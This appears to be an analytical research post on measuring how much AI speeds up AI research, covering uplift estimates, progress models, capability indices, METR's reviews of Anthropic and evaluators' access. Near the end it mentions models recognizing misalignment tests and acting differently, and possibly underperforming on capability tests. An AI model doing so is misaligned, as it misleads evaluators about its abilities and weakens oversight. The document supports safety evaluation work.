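People may also divide their time badly. Suppose the researcher enjoys coding with agents so much that they spend six hours a day on it instead of four, leaving two for everything else. Code output is still eight times what it was, but the output of other work has halved. Uplift is then √(8 × 0.5), or 2x instead of 2.83x. Anthropic's code records would be the same in both cases.

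The share of time spent coding matters more than any of the values of σ in Kwa's table. This table varies the share along with the corrections, assuming that people produce as much of everything else as before:

| Correction | Useful code | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8x | 1.87x | 2.83x | 4.29x |
| 1.83x wordier | 4.4x | 1.56x | 2.09x | 2.81x |
| 1.5x wordier, and half the code nearly worthless | 2.7x | 1.34x | 1.63x | 1.99x |

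The bottom row is close to a scenario from Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's first trial, who commented on a draft of Kwa's analysis. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2x is plausible, but thinks Kwa drew too strong a conclusion from a single metric and too easily dismissed the question of who counts as a contributor. Others at METR also disagree with the modeling assumptions and the conclusion. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x.

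Rush's caution seems justified. Even without any correction, uplift is only 2x if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and Kwa's value for that share comes from informal guesses. The eightfold rise makes an uplift near 1x hard to believe, but it can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2x.

Anthropic could narrow the range with data it already has. Its engineers could grade a random sample of code changes from 2024 and 2026 for usefulness, without knowing the year, and rewrite a few of the recent ones by hand to measure how wordy they are. The company could also check how much of the code merged last winter is still in use.

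### Experiments run

Experiments are a more direct measure of research value than code because they test ideas. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter rose during 2026 and in August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The increase correlates with greater use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power also grew significantly over the period.

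That caveat could account for the whole increase. Suppose each researcher now runs twice as many experiments and has twice as much computing power. If a shortage of chips had been limiting researchers, they would have doubled their experiments without AI, and the uplift would be zero. If they had instead lacked time to write and launch experiments, the extra chips would have sat idle without AI, and much of the increase would be due to AI. An evaluator could separate these explanations by looking at teams whose computing allocation stayed the same while their use of agents grew. These teams would still have to choose between many small experiments and a few large ones, so the evaluator should also record the size of each experiment.

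A count also gives a minor check the same weight as a decisive test. A total can hide large changes within it, as happened at OpenAI in August. On August 7, the company restricted where staff could run Astra, one of its newest models, after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analyzed. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the decline, so total computing power in this work fell by only about 2%.

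Better research can even lower the number of experiments. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose its experiments so well that it typically needed less than half as much computation as the experts. A laboratory whose agents gave equally good advice might run fewer experiments for each useful result. A better measure would be the number of experiments that changed a decision, such as whether to include a new method in the next large training run. Managers could record these experiments when they make the decision, before anyone knows which ones will look important later.

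### How researchers spend their time

OpenAI's November report included how researchers spend their time, grouping it with agent usage as an input to research. OpenAI's September breakdown instead sorted agents' tokens by type of work. Tokens reflect what researchers delegate, and the number used for coding can rise while researchers spend fewer of their own hours on it.

Time records are useful for finding bottlenecks. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and limit further progress. If researchers used to spend half the week coding but now spend half of it checking agents' work, a better coding agent will help them less than a reliable way to check its output.

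On their own, however, time shares can't measure uplift. In Kwa's simple model, researchers spend half their time coding whether AI has doubled their code output or multiplied it by eight. Time shares are most useful when combined with code output, because they help show which row of Kwa's substitution table is closest to the truth. A company whose code output has risen eightfold while coding has fallen to 17% of working time is probably in the first row, where extra code adds little.

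An evaluator also needs the shares of time spent on each task before AI, which few companies recorded. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) provides a rough substitute. In it, Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analyzing and rewriting it. If the same 38% applied to Anthropic's contributors, Kwa's uncorrected estimate would fall to 2.2x. The 38% is a model's guess about a different occupation, so this calculation mainly shows how much the estimate depends on a share that nobody measured at the time.

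A company could easily measure how its researchers now divide their time by messaging them at random moments to ask what they are doing, which avoids relying on their memory of the week. The question should allow for two activities at once, because someone may be reading a paper while several agents write code. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so it would also need to report the results by role. Otherwise, hiring more infrastructure engineers could look like a change in how researchers work.

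### Estimates from transcripts

A transcript of a person's exchange with a model contains the task itself, so a second model can read it and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Tamkin and McCrory used this method for their estimate of economy-wide productivity, in the same study that produced Claude's figures for programmers. Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations from its Claude chatbot and had Claude make two estimates for each one:

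- how many hours a competent professional with the relevant skills and background would need for the task
- how many minutes the user spent on it, including reading, typing and trying out suggestions

The time saving is one minus the time with AI divided by the time without it. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI reduced this by about 80%, a 5x speedup. The savings varied widely. Users developed teaching materials in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would otherwise have taken 4.5 hours, whereas people checking diagnostic images saved only 20% of their time.

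Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of unaided time in two ways. Rewording the instructions made little difference, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions, but this shows only that Claude is consistent. The more demanding test compared Claude's estimates with the actual times developers had recorded for 1,000 software tasks. On a logarithmic scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. This is a respectable result, given that Claude saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code.

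Correlation is the wrong standard for measuring uplift, though. If Claude's estimates had all been twice the true times, the correlation would have been perfect, but the calculated uplift would have been twice as high as it should be. In the test, Claude overestimated the time for short tasks, underestimated it for long ones and tended to overestimate overall. Anthropic published no comparable test for the time users spent with AI, which the uplift calculation also requires.

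Anthropic also can't observe what people do after a conversation ends. An 80% time saving cuts a 90-minute task to 18 minutes, a 5x speedup. If the user then spends 20 minutes checking and correcting the result, the task takes 38 minutes and the speedup falls to 2.4x. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that randomized trials have usually found smaller savings, including 56%, 26% and 14%, and sometimes none.

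METR objects that the conversations are a selective sample, because people are more likely to use Claude for tasks that it speeds up more. For example, a researcher might have ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. Claude can cut four of them to 12 minutes each but can't help with the other six, so the researcher doesn't use it for those. The transcripts would show a 5x speedup, but the ten tasks together would take 6.8 hours instead of ten, an uplift of only 1.47x.

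Anthropic recognized that selection was likely and partly corrected for it when extending its results to the economy, by assuming no improvement in any standard occupational task missing from its sample. But this doesn't correct for selection within categories such as data analysis, where people bring only some of the work to Claude.

A developer that applied the method to its researchers' sessions with coding agents would introduce the same bias. It could avoid this by sampling working hours at random instead of sessions. It would ask researchers what they did in each sampled hour and use a model to estimate the unaided time only where AI was involved. In the example, the researcher spends 12% of the time on tasks with a 5x speedup and 88% on tasks with none. Weighting the two speedups by those shares gives 1.47x, the same uplift as for the whole list.

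## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

A team that works twice as fast will rarely improve its models at twice the rate. Its experiments still need computing power, and part of each new model's improvement comes from a larger training run, whose size doesn't depend on how fast researchers work. Discoveries also get harder as people use up the easy ones. Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast its models improve, so an evaluator who knows how much AI speeds up researchers still has to work out how much that speeds up progress. OpenAI also cautioned in September that, because of bottlenecks, its overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of research activity.

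### Labor and computing power

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes the conversion in two steps. The first estimates how much faster researchers find better algorithms, meaning ways to get more capability from the same computing power:

research progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Research progress is L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is serial labor acceleration and C is the factor by which computing power for experiments has grown. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles research progress. If L is 4 and computing power hasn't changed, research progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.14 times what it was.

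The second step allows for larger training runs. Greenblatt thinks about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from more computing power in training. Uplift affects only the algorithms:

overall progress = 2/3 × research progress + 1/3

A labor acceleration of 4x therefore gives overall progress of about 1.75x. Doubling overall progress would require research progress of 2.5x, which takes a labor acceleration of about 5.3x.

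Greenblatt's own guess for Claude Mythos Preview is a 1.55x speedup, which would make overall progress only about 18% faster. In February, Amodei had estimated a similar total speedup of 15% to 20%.

Kwa made the easy mistake of stopping after the first step. Kwa applied the same exponents to the 2.83x uplift inferred from Anthropic's code output, got 1.77x, and compared this with Anthropic's threshold, concluding that an uplift of about 3.5x would reach it. But the 1.77x is for research progress, while the threshold is for overall progress. Under Greenblatt's full model, a 2.83x uplift would give overall progress of 1.5x, and reaching the threshold would take an uplift of 5.3x.

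### How much depends on the exponents

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor.

| Exponents for labor and computing power | Overall progress from 4x labor | Labor acceleration that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.34x | 21x |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1.76x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2.09x | 3.7x |

A true 4x uplift would have multiplied progress by about 2.6 if the labor exponent were 0.7, but only by about 1.5 if it were 0.3. An evaluator could therefore measure uplift perfectly and still not know whether a company had crossed the threshold of doubling progress.

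The result also depends on the assumption that better algorithms account for two-thirds of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. Kwa estimates that computing power grows threefold a year. If training runs grow at that rate, better algorithms account for log 6 ÷ (log 6 + log 3), or 62% of progress, which is close to Greenblatt's figure. But in Anthropic's policy example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so algorithms account for only half of progress. Research progress would then have to reach 3x, and labor acceleration 7.4x.

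The formula also assumes that extra labor can always make up for a shortage of chips. Greenblatt thinks this is roughly right for increases of less than about 30x, but acknowledges that the two may substitute for each other less easily. The formula uses an elasticity of substitution of 1, while the lowest value in the table of estimates from code output is 0.5. At 0.5, research progress could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.45, or 2.2x, without more chips. Overall progress could not exceed 1.8x, so no amount of uplift would double it.

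### When ideas get harder to find

Greenblatt's figures apply at the moment the uplift arrives. Sustaining the faster pace takes more uplift, because a company that makes discoveries faster also runs out of easy ones sooner.

Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Until now, staff and computing power have grown just fast enough to keep up, so efficiency has doubled every six months. AI then raises research progress to 2.5x, and the next doubling takes 2.4 months. The doubling after that needs 1.5 times as much research, but in 2.4 months staff and computing power have grown enough to supply only 1.18 times as much. Research progress falls to about 2x and overall progress to about 1.6x. To bring overall progress back to 2x, labor acceleration would have to rise from 5.3x to about 8.2x, and then keep rising.

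Cotra uses this argument to estimate how much uplift Anthropic would need now. Cotra's simpler model gives labor and computing power equal weight, so the speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup in research progress. If research progresses at two to three times its old rate, the required labor speedup is 4x to 9x. Cotra thinks the requirement may be about 10x after several months of faster progress, though it could be substantially more or less. Greenblatt believes the model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give around 8x.

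Growth in computing power also speeds up research, which complicates estimates of AI's effect. Kwa calculates that if computing power grew eightfold over two years while labor acceleration reached 3.5x, research would run 5.1 times as fast, even though AI's contribution alone would have less than doubled its speed. This is a fair warning about how fast research could get, but the models would probably not improve 5.1 times as fast, because past growth in computing power has been needed to offset the increasing difficulty of discoveries.

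### Anthropic's much higher estimate

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take an uplift roughly ten times what it had observed. Its staff had reported an uplift of about 4x, so the requirement would be around 40x. Anthropic and Greenblatt agree that progress rises much less than productivity, but their estimates of the uplift needed to double progress differ by a factor of about eight.

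Anthropic did not publish its calculation. If it modelled overall progress as uplift raised to a constant power a, its figure of 40x for doubling progress means that 40^a = 2, so a is log 2 ÷ log 40, or about 0.19. A 4x uplift would then multiply overall progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3. Greenblatt's figure of 5.3x for doubling progress implies an exponent of about 0.42.

Greenblatt is very skeptical of Anthropic's 40x figure if "uplift" means serial labor acceleration. Under the Redwood formula, a 40x acceleration would make overall progress 5.4x faster, though 40x is outside the range in which Greenblatt trusts the formula. But less favorable assumptions can produce a figure like Anthropic's. If the labor exponent is 0.3 and algorithms account for half of progress, as in the policy's own example, doubling the rate of progress takes a 39x acceleration. Both assumptions are at the pessimistic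 end of what seems reasonable, so 40x is possible but looks too high.

The 40x requirement is also consistent with different effects from a 4x uplift. If labor and chips are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of about 0.55, Greenblatt's other assumptions still give a requirement of about 40x. But a 4x uplift would then make overall progress 1.5x as fast instead of 1.3x, because extra labor helps considerably at first and much less later.

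Greenblatt also considered that Anthropic may have meant only that progress would double when its staff survey reached 40x. If staff who report 4x are really getting 1.55x, a reported 40x could correspond to a much smaller true uplift, and there might be little disagreement about the exponents. Anthropic could settle this by saying which kind of uplift its estimate refers to. Greenblatt wanted the company to publish its model, even informally, or have a third party review it. This matters for safety because an exponent that is too low would make the threshold look farther away than it is.

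### Evidence that could settle the exponents

A developer could estimate the exponents by changing one input while holding the other fixed. It might double the computing power of randomly chosen research projects, keep their staff the same, and compare their results with those of other projects. Under Greenblatt's main exponents, the extra chips should make progress 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. If the labor exponent is 0.3, they should make it 2^0.7, or 1.62, times as fast. The best measure of results would be how much training compute each project's improvements save once the company has tested them at scale. Results vary so much between projects that the experiment would need many of them to distinguish 1.37x from 1.62x. But large laboratories already move chips between teams often, and could randomize some of those decisions with little extra effort.

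Records from before researchers used AI could also help. If a team's staff doubled in a year when its computing power barely changed, its progress over the next year would be evidence about the labor exponent. But adding staff is different from making existing staff faster, so this method would probably underestimate the effect of serial acceleration.

### Looking for a bend in capabilities

A company can avoid the exponents by measuring how fast its models improve. This needs a scale that remains useful as benchmarks saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes one, and Epoch AI uses the paper's method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on a single scale, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, while model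 B takes only the hard test and scores 50%. The index rates B above A even though B never took the easy test. A chain of overlapping tests can link models released years apart.

If AI is speeding up research, the line of scores over time should bend upwards. Epoch AI found that the method could reliably detect such bends in simulated data.

Anthropic built its own version, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It keeps only the models that set a new high for the company, fits one straight line to the earlier ones and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier slope. With Mythos Preview included, this ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which recent model Anthropic chose as the bend between the two lines. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the bend at Opus 4.6,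 it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but Opus 4.6 was released two months before Mythos Preview, and the higher ratio depends almost entirely on one model's score.

That score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure how capable Mythos Preview was. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars on the model's score were still large. The company was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to the model's strengths. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only about one point above the old trend, within the margin of error. This suggested that the jump was specific to Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.7 was less capable, so its score might not have reflected a real acceleration.

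Anthropic uses the index to rule out acceleration by AI, reasoning that if progress as a whole has not accelerated, AI can't have accelerated it. This is true only if progress would have stayed steady without AI. If discoveries are getting harder, AI could be preventing a slowdown, and the index would still show steady progress.

A capability trend can bend upward without AI causing it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, long before AI could do much research by itself. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. In another analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, apparently also because of reasoning models. A human discovery can therefore nearly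 double the pace of progress for a year or more, so identifying the cause of a similar bend now requires separate evidence.

### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that the bend at Mythos Preview did not reflect a doubling due to AI.

The most direct evidence was that people had made the advances responsible. Anthropic interviewed the researchers, who confirmed that they had worked without significant help from the models available at the time. The company admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive, though it shared more with outside reviewers. The interviews are good evidence about who had the ideas but weaker evidence about timing, since a model that wrote code for hundreds of failed experiments might have brought a human discovery forward by months without anyone considering its help significant.

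Anthropic also argued that the index's slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, so even if AI caused the bend, Mythos Preview did not. Greenblatt replied that if less capable models had already sped up research a great deal, a more capable one should speed it up even more. Greenblatt called the issue minor or moderate, but the reply seems correct. Since the threshold also covers expected progress, a large effect from older models would be a reason for more concern about the new one. Anthropic's argument is reassuring only if the interviews had already shown that AI did not cause the bend.

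The company's third reason, that productivity is only weakly linked to progress, depends on the disputed 40x figure. The remaining reason was that several research contributions by Mythos Preview that were initially claimed to be major had turned out to be smaller. Those cases are evidence against large individual discoveries by the model, but thousands of small time savings could still add up to a considerable acceleration without producing any claim worth investigating.

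Together, these reasons made it plausible in April that most of the bend came from human research, but they could not rule out a substantial contribution from AI.

### What METR found by October

By autumn, more models were available for estimating the trend. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's baseline period began in March 2024, so it already includes most of the faster growth that came with reasoning models.

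The interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave METR ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates its acceleration. It could also mean that Anthropic's models are just less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make 1.4 a less reliable estimate for Anthropic. After considering its other evidence, METR settled on about 2x but would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

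The shape of the curve is also debatable. In a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph with other trend lines. A one-time jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the data quite well. The fit was informal, judged by eye from few data points. The choice of trend line still matters for forecasts, because a steeper slope may continue but a jump need not happen again.

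METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states it more broadly, saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year ago. Progress in judgment or in choosing research problems could be slower without affecting the index much.

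METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thought other factors had probably influenced the initial speedup in late 2025. The public can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that METR had observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If a shortage of chips were limiting research as severely as Anthropic's 40x implies, METR would probably have noticed some sign of it.

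These estimates allow a rough test of the two exponents. If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration from 1x to 1.9x, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.72x. Under Greenblatt's model, that pace requires a labor acceleration of 3.8x, or more if ideas have become harder to find. With the exponent of 0.19 that Anthropic's April estimate implies, it requires about 18x.

Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff now informally put their uplift from internal models at about 12x, and notes that this is surprisingly close to a requirement of 10x. Some of that agreement is probably luck. If staff were reporting speed, 12x would correspond to roughly 2x to 5x in value, based on the relationship between the two in METR's survey. That range includes 3.8x but is far below 18x. This test favors Greenblatt's exponents over Anthropic's, though it relies on informal reports and a guess about attribution.

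### The latest statements on the pace of progress

In September, Anthropic still publicly described Claude Fable 5.1's ability to speed up the company's research as in line with current trends. Brinsa reports that METR had meanwhile calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the first week of November, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the amendment of November 10 it stated that it had done so.

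That statement is hard to reconcile with the April estimate. With an exponent of 0.19, even a true uplift of 12x would speed up overall progress by only about 1.6x. Anthropic must therefore expect its next models to help its staff far more than current ones do, no longer believe that doubling the pace of progress takes a 40x uplift, or think that AI is speeding up progress in some way that staff uplift doesn't capture. Anthropic could show which by publishing its current estimate of the exponent.

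OpenAI has begun tracking its own index, the "OpenAI ECI", which its November report listed among the company's research outputs, alongside code and experiments. It is the only one of these outputs that measures the models themselves, so it is the closest measure of the pace of progress. Comparing it with Anthropic's index could help explain an upward bend in the scores. If both companies' scores bent upwards at the same time, a likely cause would be a technique or a supply of chips available to both. A bend at only one company would suggest a cause particular to that company, such as earlier access to a model it had not released.

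## Comparing the two kinds of evidence before a release decision

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks, and its staff have just started using it. Before the release, someone has to judge whether the model could replace researchers, or speed them up enough to matter for safety. Autonomy tests can produce numbers within days, but most of the evidence about how much the model speeds up researchers will arrive after the decision. For example, a change in the trend of a company's capability scores becomes visible only after several models, too late for a decision about the first of them.

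### Six weeks of evidence

| Time since staff got the model | Autonomy | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Raw scores, about a day after the runs start | First impressions |
| Weeks 2 and 3 | Scores corrected after people have read the transcripts; a two-week outside evaluation | A staff survey |
| Weeks 4 to 6 | Repeat runs with better scaffolds; experts' grades for a sample of the agent's work | A month of code and experiment records; a small fixed-task trial, if recruitment began early |
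| Week 10 | | A trial with 1,300 tasks |
| Week 12 | | An outside study like METR's at Anthropic |

An evaluator might want to detect an uplift as small as 1.1x when comparing the new model with the one staff already use, because successive models can differ only slightly. A trial needs about 1,300 tasks to do this. At two hours each, the tasks take 2,600 working hours, or about five weeks for 50 people who each contribute ten hours a week. The calendar also includes three weeks for recruitment and one for analysis, which is optimistic.

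Distinguishing an uplift of 1.5x from 2x takes only about 150 tasks. But METR warns that trials may become more expensive as tasks take longer to do without AI. If 75 tasks take two hours each with AI and the other 75 take four hours each without it, the trial needs 450 hours of work. If the tasks without AI take 20 hours each, it needs 1,650 hours, which is more than three weeks for the same 50 people.

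Participants also need time to learn what a new model does well, and a better model may replace it before they do. In November, METR published its judgment of the models that Anthropic had 16 weeks earlier, on July 15. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, dates the review of Anthropic's February risk report to May 8, about a month after the company had described a stronger model, Mythos Preview.

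Autonomy tests avoid most of this delay because the evaluator can reuse the tasks, the scoring programs and the human results. Only the model changes, so a new round takes days.

Keeping a model from customers doesn't stop it from speeding up research inside the company, so the release date matters less for acceleration than it might seem. In its study of Anthropic, METR recorded the day each model became available to most employees, which Brinsa considers one of the most useful dates in the assessment. An uplift result that comes too late for the release can still help a company decide how widely its staff should use the model and how cautious to be about the next one.

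### Feasibility and cost

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues rated how feasible it would be to collect each kind of evidence:

| Evidence | Feasibility | Example of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone on research tasks | High | About $2,300 to run a model once on each of TasteVal's eight tasks |
| People alone, AI alone and both together | Moderate | About $74,000 for participants' working time in METR's first trial, or $390,000 for 1,300 tasks |
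| Computing power needed to reach a given capability | Moderate to high | Little, unless the company has to train new models for the comparison |

They rated tests of AI alone highly because developers already run them routinely, and the tests mainly require design work, computing power and engineering time. They rated trials lower because it takes effort to recruit experts and design the rules. Human performance is also less reproducible, so trials are harder to compare from year to year.

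Both ratings now look generous. The high rating is right for rerunning an existing test, but new tests need human baselines. TasteVal's baselines would have cost about $220,000 if each of its 24 experts had done one run at the average price. Chan and colleagues' list of costs for trials leaves out persuading people to give up AI, which became METR's biggest problem. They suggest researchers' own reports as a less demanding and less objective substitute, and an evaluator with six weeks will probably have to rely on those reports.

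### Code that passed the tests but wasn't ready to use

AI slowed developers down in METR's first trial, although one of the models they used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could complete about half of METR's one-hour test tasks alone. METR tried to explain this contradiction in its *Research Update* (August 2025) by grading an agent's work in two ways.

METR took 18 tasks from two of the code libraries in its first trial, 15 from stdlib and three from Hypothesis. The libraries' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks, and METR ran the original developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the human solution online.

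The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. That is close to the rate expected from its time horizon, so the tasks weren't unusually hard for it. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, checking the core function, tests, documentation, formatting and general code quality. None was good enough for the project to accept without changes. Because the sample was so small, the true share of acceptable work could be as high as 22%.

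Four of the 15 submissions passed the original developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one got part of the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each of the 15 submissions. The four that passed would need an average of 26 minutes each, which is about a third of the original work.

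Unfinished code doesn't fully explain the slowdown, though. If developers could hand a 78-minute task to AI and spend 42 minutes fixing the result, their uplift would be 1.86x. At the trial's 0.84x, the same task would take 93 minutes, 51 more than the repair alone. Reviewing AI output and waiting for it took up about 13% of developers' time on AI-allowed tasks, or 12 of the 93 minutes. Much of the rest probably went on writing instructions, trying suggestions that didn't work, and doing parts of the task by hand. METR's repair times may also be too low, because its reviewers could compare each submission with the finished human solution, while a developer has to find the faults before fixing them.

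The two results disagreed partly because the automated tests graded only some of the job, and partly because a pass rate leaves out the human time spent before and after the agent's work. Even if the tests covered the whole job, the pass rate would still leave out that time.

The 0% figure is easy to overinterpret. Both libraries have very high standards, so a less demanding project would probably accept more of the agent's code. METR used a basic scaffold and did not grade people's first drafts in the same way, though people also spent an average of nine minutes fixing their work after review in the no-AI half of the trial. Current agents may well write the missing tests and documentation.

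The method is still more useful than the result, and it can be done in six weeks. An evaluator could choose 50 tasks that a research team completed before it had AI, restore the code as it stood then, and give the tasks to the new agent. Team members who don't remember the original solutions would bring each result up to standard while someone timed them. At 42 minutes each, this would take 35 hours. The evaluator would then add the time spent writing instructions and compare the total with the old completion times to get an early estimate of uplift on these tasks.

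### Does autonomy keep its lead?

Autonomy tests used to be fast and able to rule out a dangerous ability. Anthropic's tests can largely no longer rule one out because models now score near the maximum, and the evidence that replaced them is no easier to check than evidence about uplift. OpenAI's latest unaided success rates by type of work cover 11 weeks of records, about as long as a trial takes.

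Harder tests are also slow to build. If an evaluator wants 100 tasks that each take a person a 40-hour week, with three people attempting each one, the human baselines alone require 12,000 hours of work. The 50 people who could finish the 1,300-task trial in five weeks would need 24 weeks to complete these baselines.

However, the evaluator can do all of that before the new model exists, whereas an uplift trial can't start until people have the model. Evaluations therefore keep their speed advantage if evaluators build tasks far enough beyond what current models can do. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can complete would nearly triple during those 24 weeks, so tasks that are only slightly too hard when the work begins would be useless by the end.

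Chan and colleagues point out that capability test scores can show automation getting closer without showing how far away it is. They also note that models increasingly recognize tests for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior their developers did not intend, and act differently in them. If a model similarly underperformed on a capability test because it recognized the test, the evaluator could wrongly conclude that it was safe. Measuring uplift is more valid in principle than testing capability, because it concerns the people who actually do the research, but it has mostly lost this advantage because selection effects have made recent trials unreliable.

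A fast test at week six is probably most useful for measuring how much has changed since the last model. Suppose a sound trial found an uplift of 1.5x with the previous model. If the new model scores only slightly higher on tests where higher scores are still possible, its uplift is probably not much more than 1.5x. If it scores far higher, 1.5x is only a minimum, and the evaluator has good reason to ask for a delay or limits on internal use until a small trial is finished.

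### Who can check the results

Once a model is public, anyone with a modest budget can run a public autonomy test on it to check the developer's score. If the tasks are secret, outsiders can't run the test themselves, but the tasks' owner can still test models from several companies. An outsider can't check an uplift figure without access to the company's staff and records, which requires the company's permission.

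The incentives differ too. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong test scores for marketing and recruiting, and warn that companies may leave out weak ones. The incentive reverses when crossing a safety threshold would bring extra obligations, because a low score or a small uplift spares the company from them. Readers therefore have the most reason to doubt high scores in a product announcement and low scores in a safety report.

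Secrecy has affected the evidence on acceleration more than other safety evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and, apart from exceptions noted in the report, redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But in METR's autumn study of acceleration, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

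METR had access to a lot of information in that study. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that, for its review of the February risk report, METR had read five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Mowshowitz reports that by autumn it also had access to metrics from several stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment.

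The public can check much less. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Readers would need compute figures to test this, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted report either.

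The rules have since changed. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

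| | METR's study at Anthropic, August to October | METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Embedded assessors at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Records and interviews, but Anthropic could decline requests | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information |
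| What they can publish | Their conclusions, and whether these depended on redacted evidence | Their assessments, and whether they think a redaction was justified | Their own findings, though OpenAI can ask for a delay |

Anthropic's new terms are an improvement because METR can now publicly object to a redaction. But the narrow categories of information that Anthropic can redact include model architectures, so it could still withhold some evidence about why its models are improving. OpenAI's right to ask for delays matters more for uplift than for most other findings, because a result that is already weeks old can't be delayed much longer and still be useful.

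Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic to be a check on it, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. The point about access seems the strongest, because an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Still, METR's November review contradicted Anthropic's public position by finding it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, so the ties did not prevent an unwelcome conclusion.

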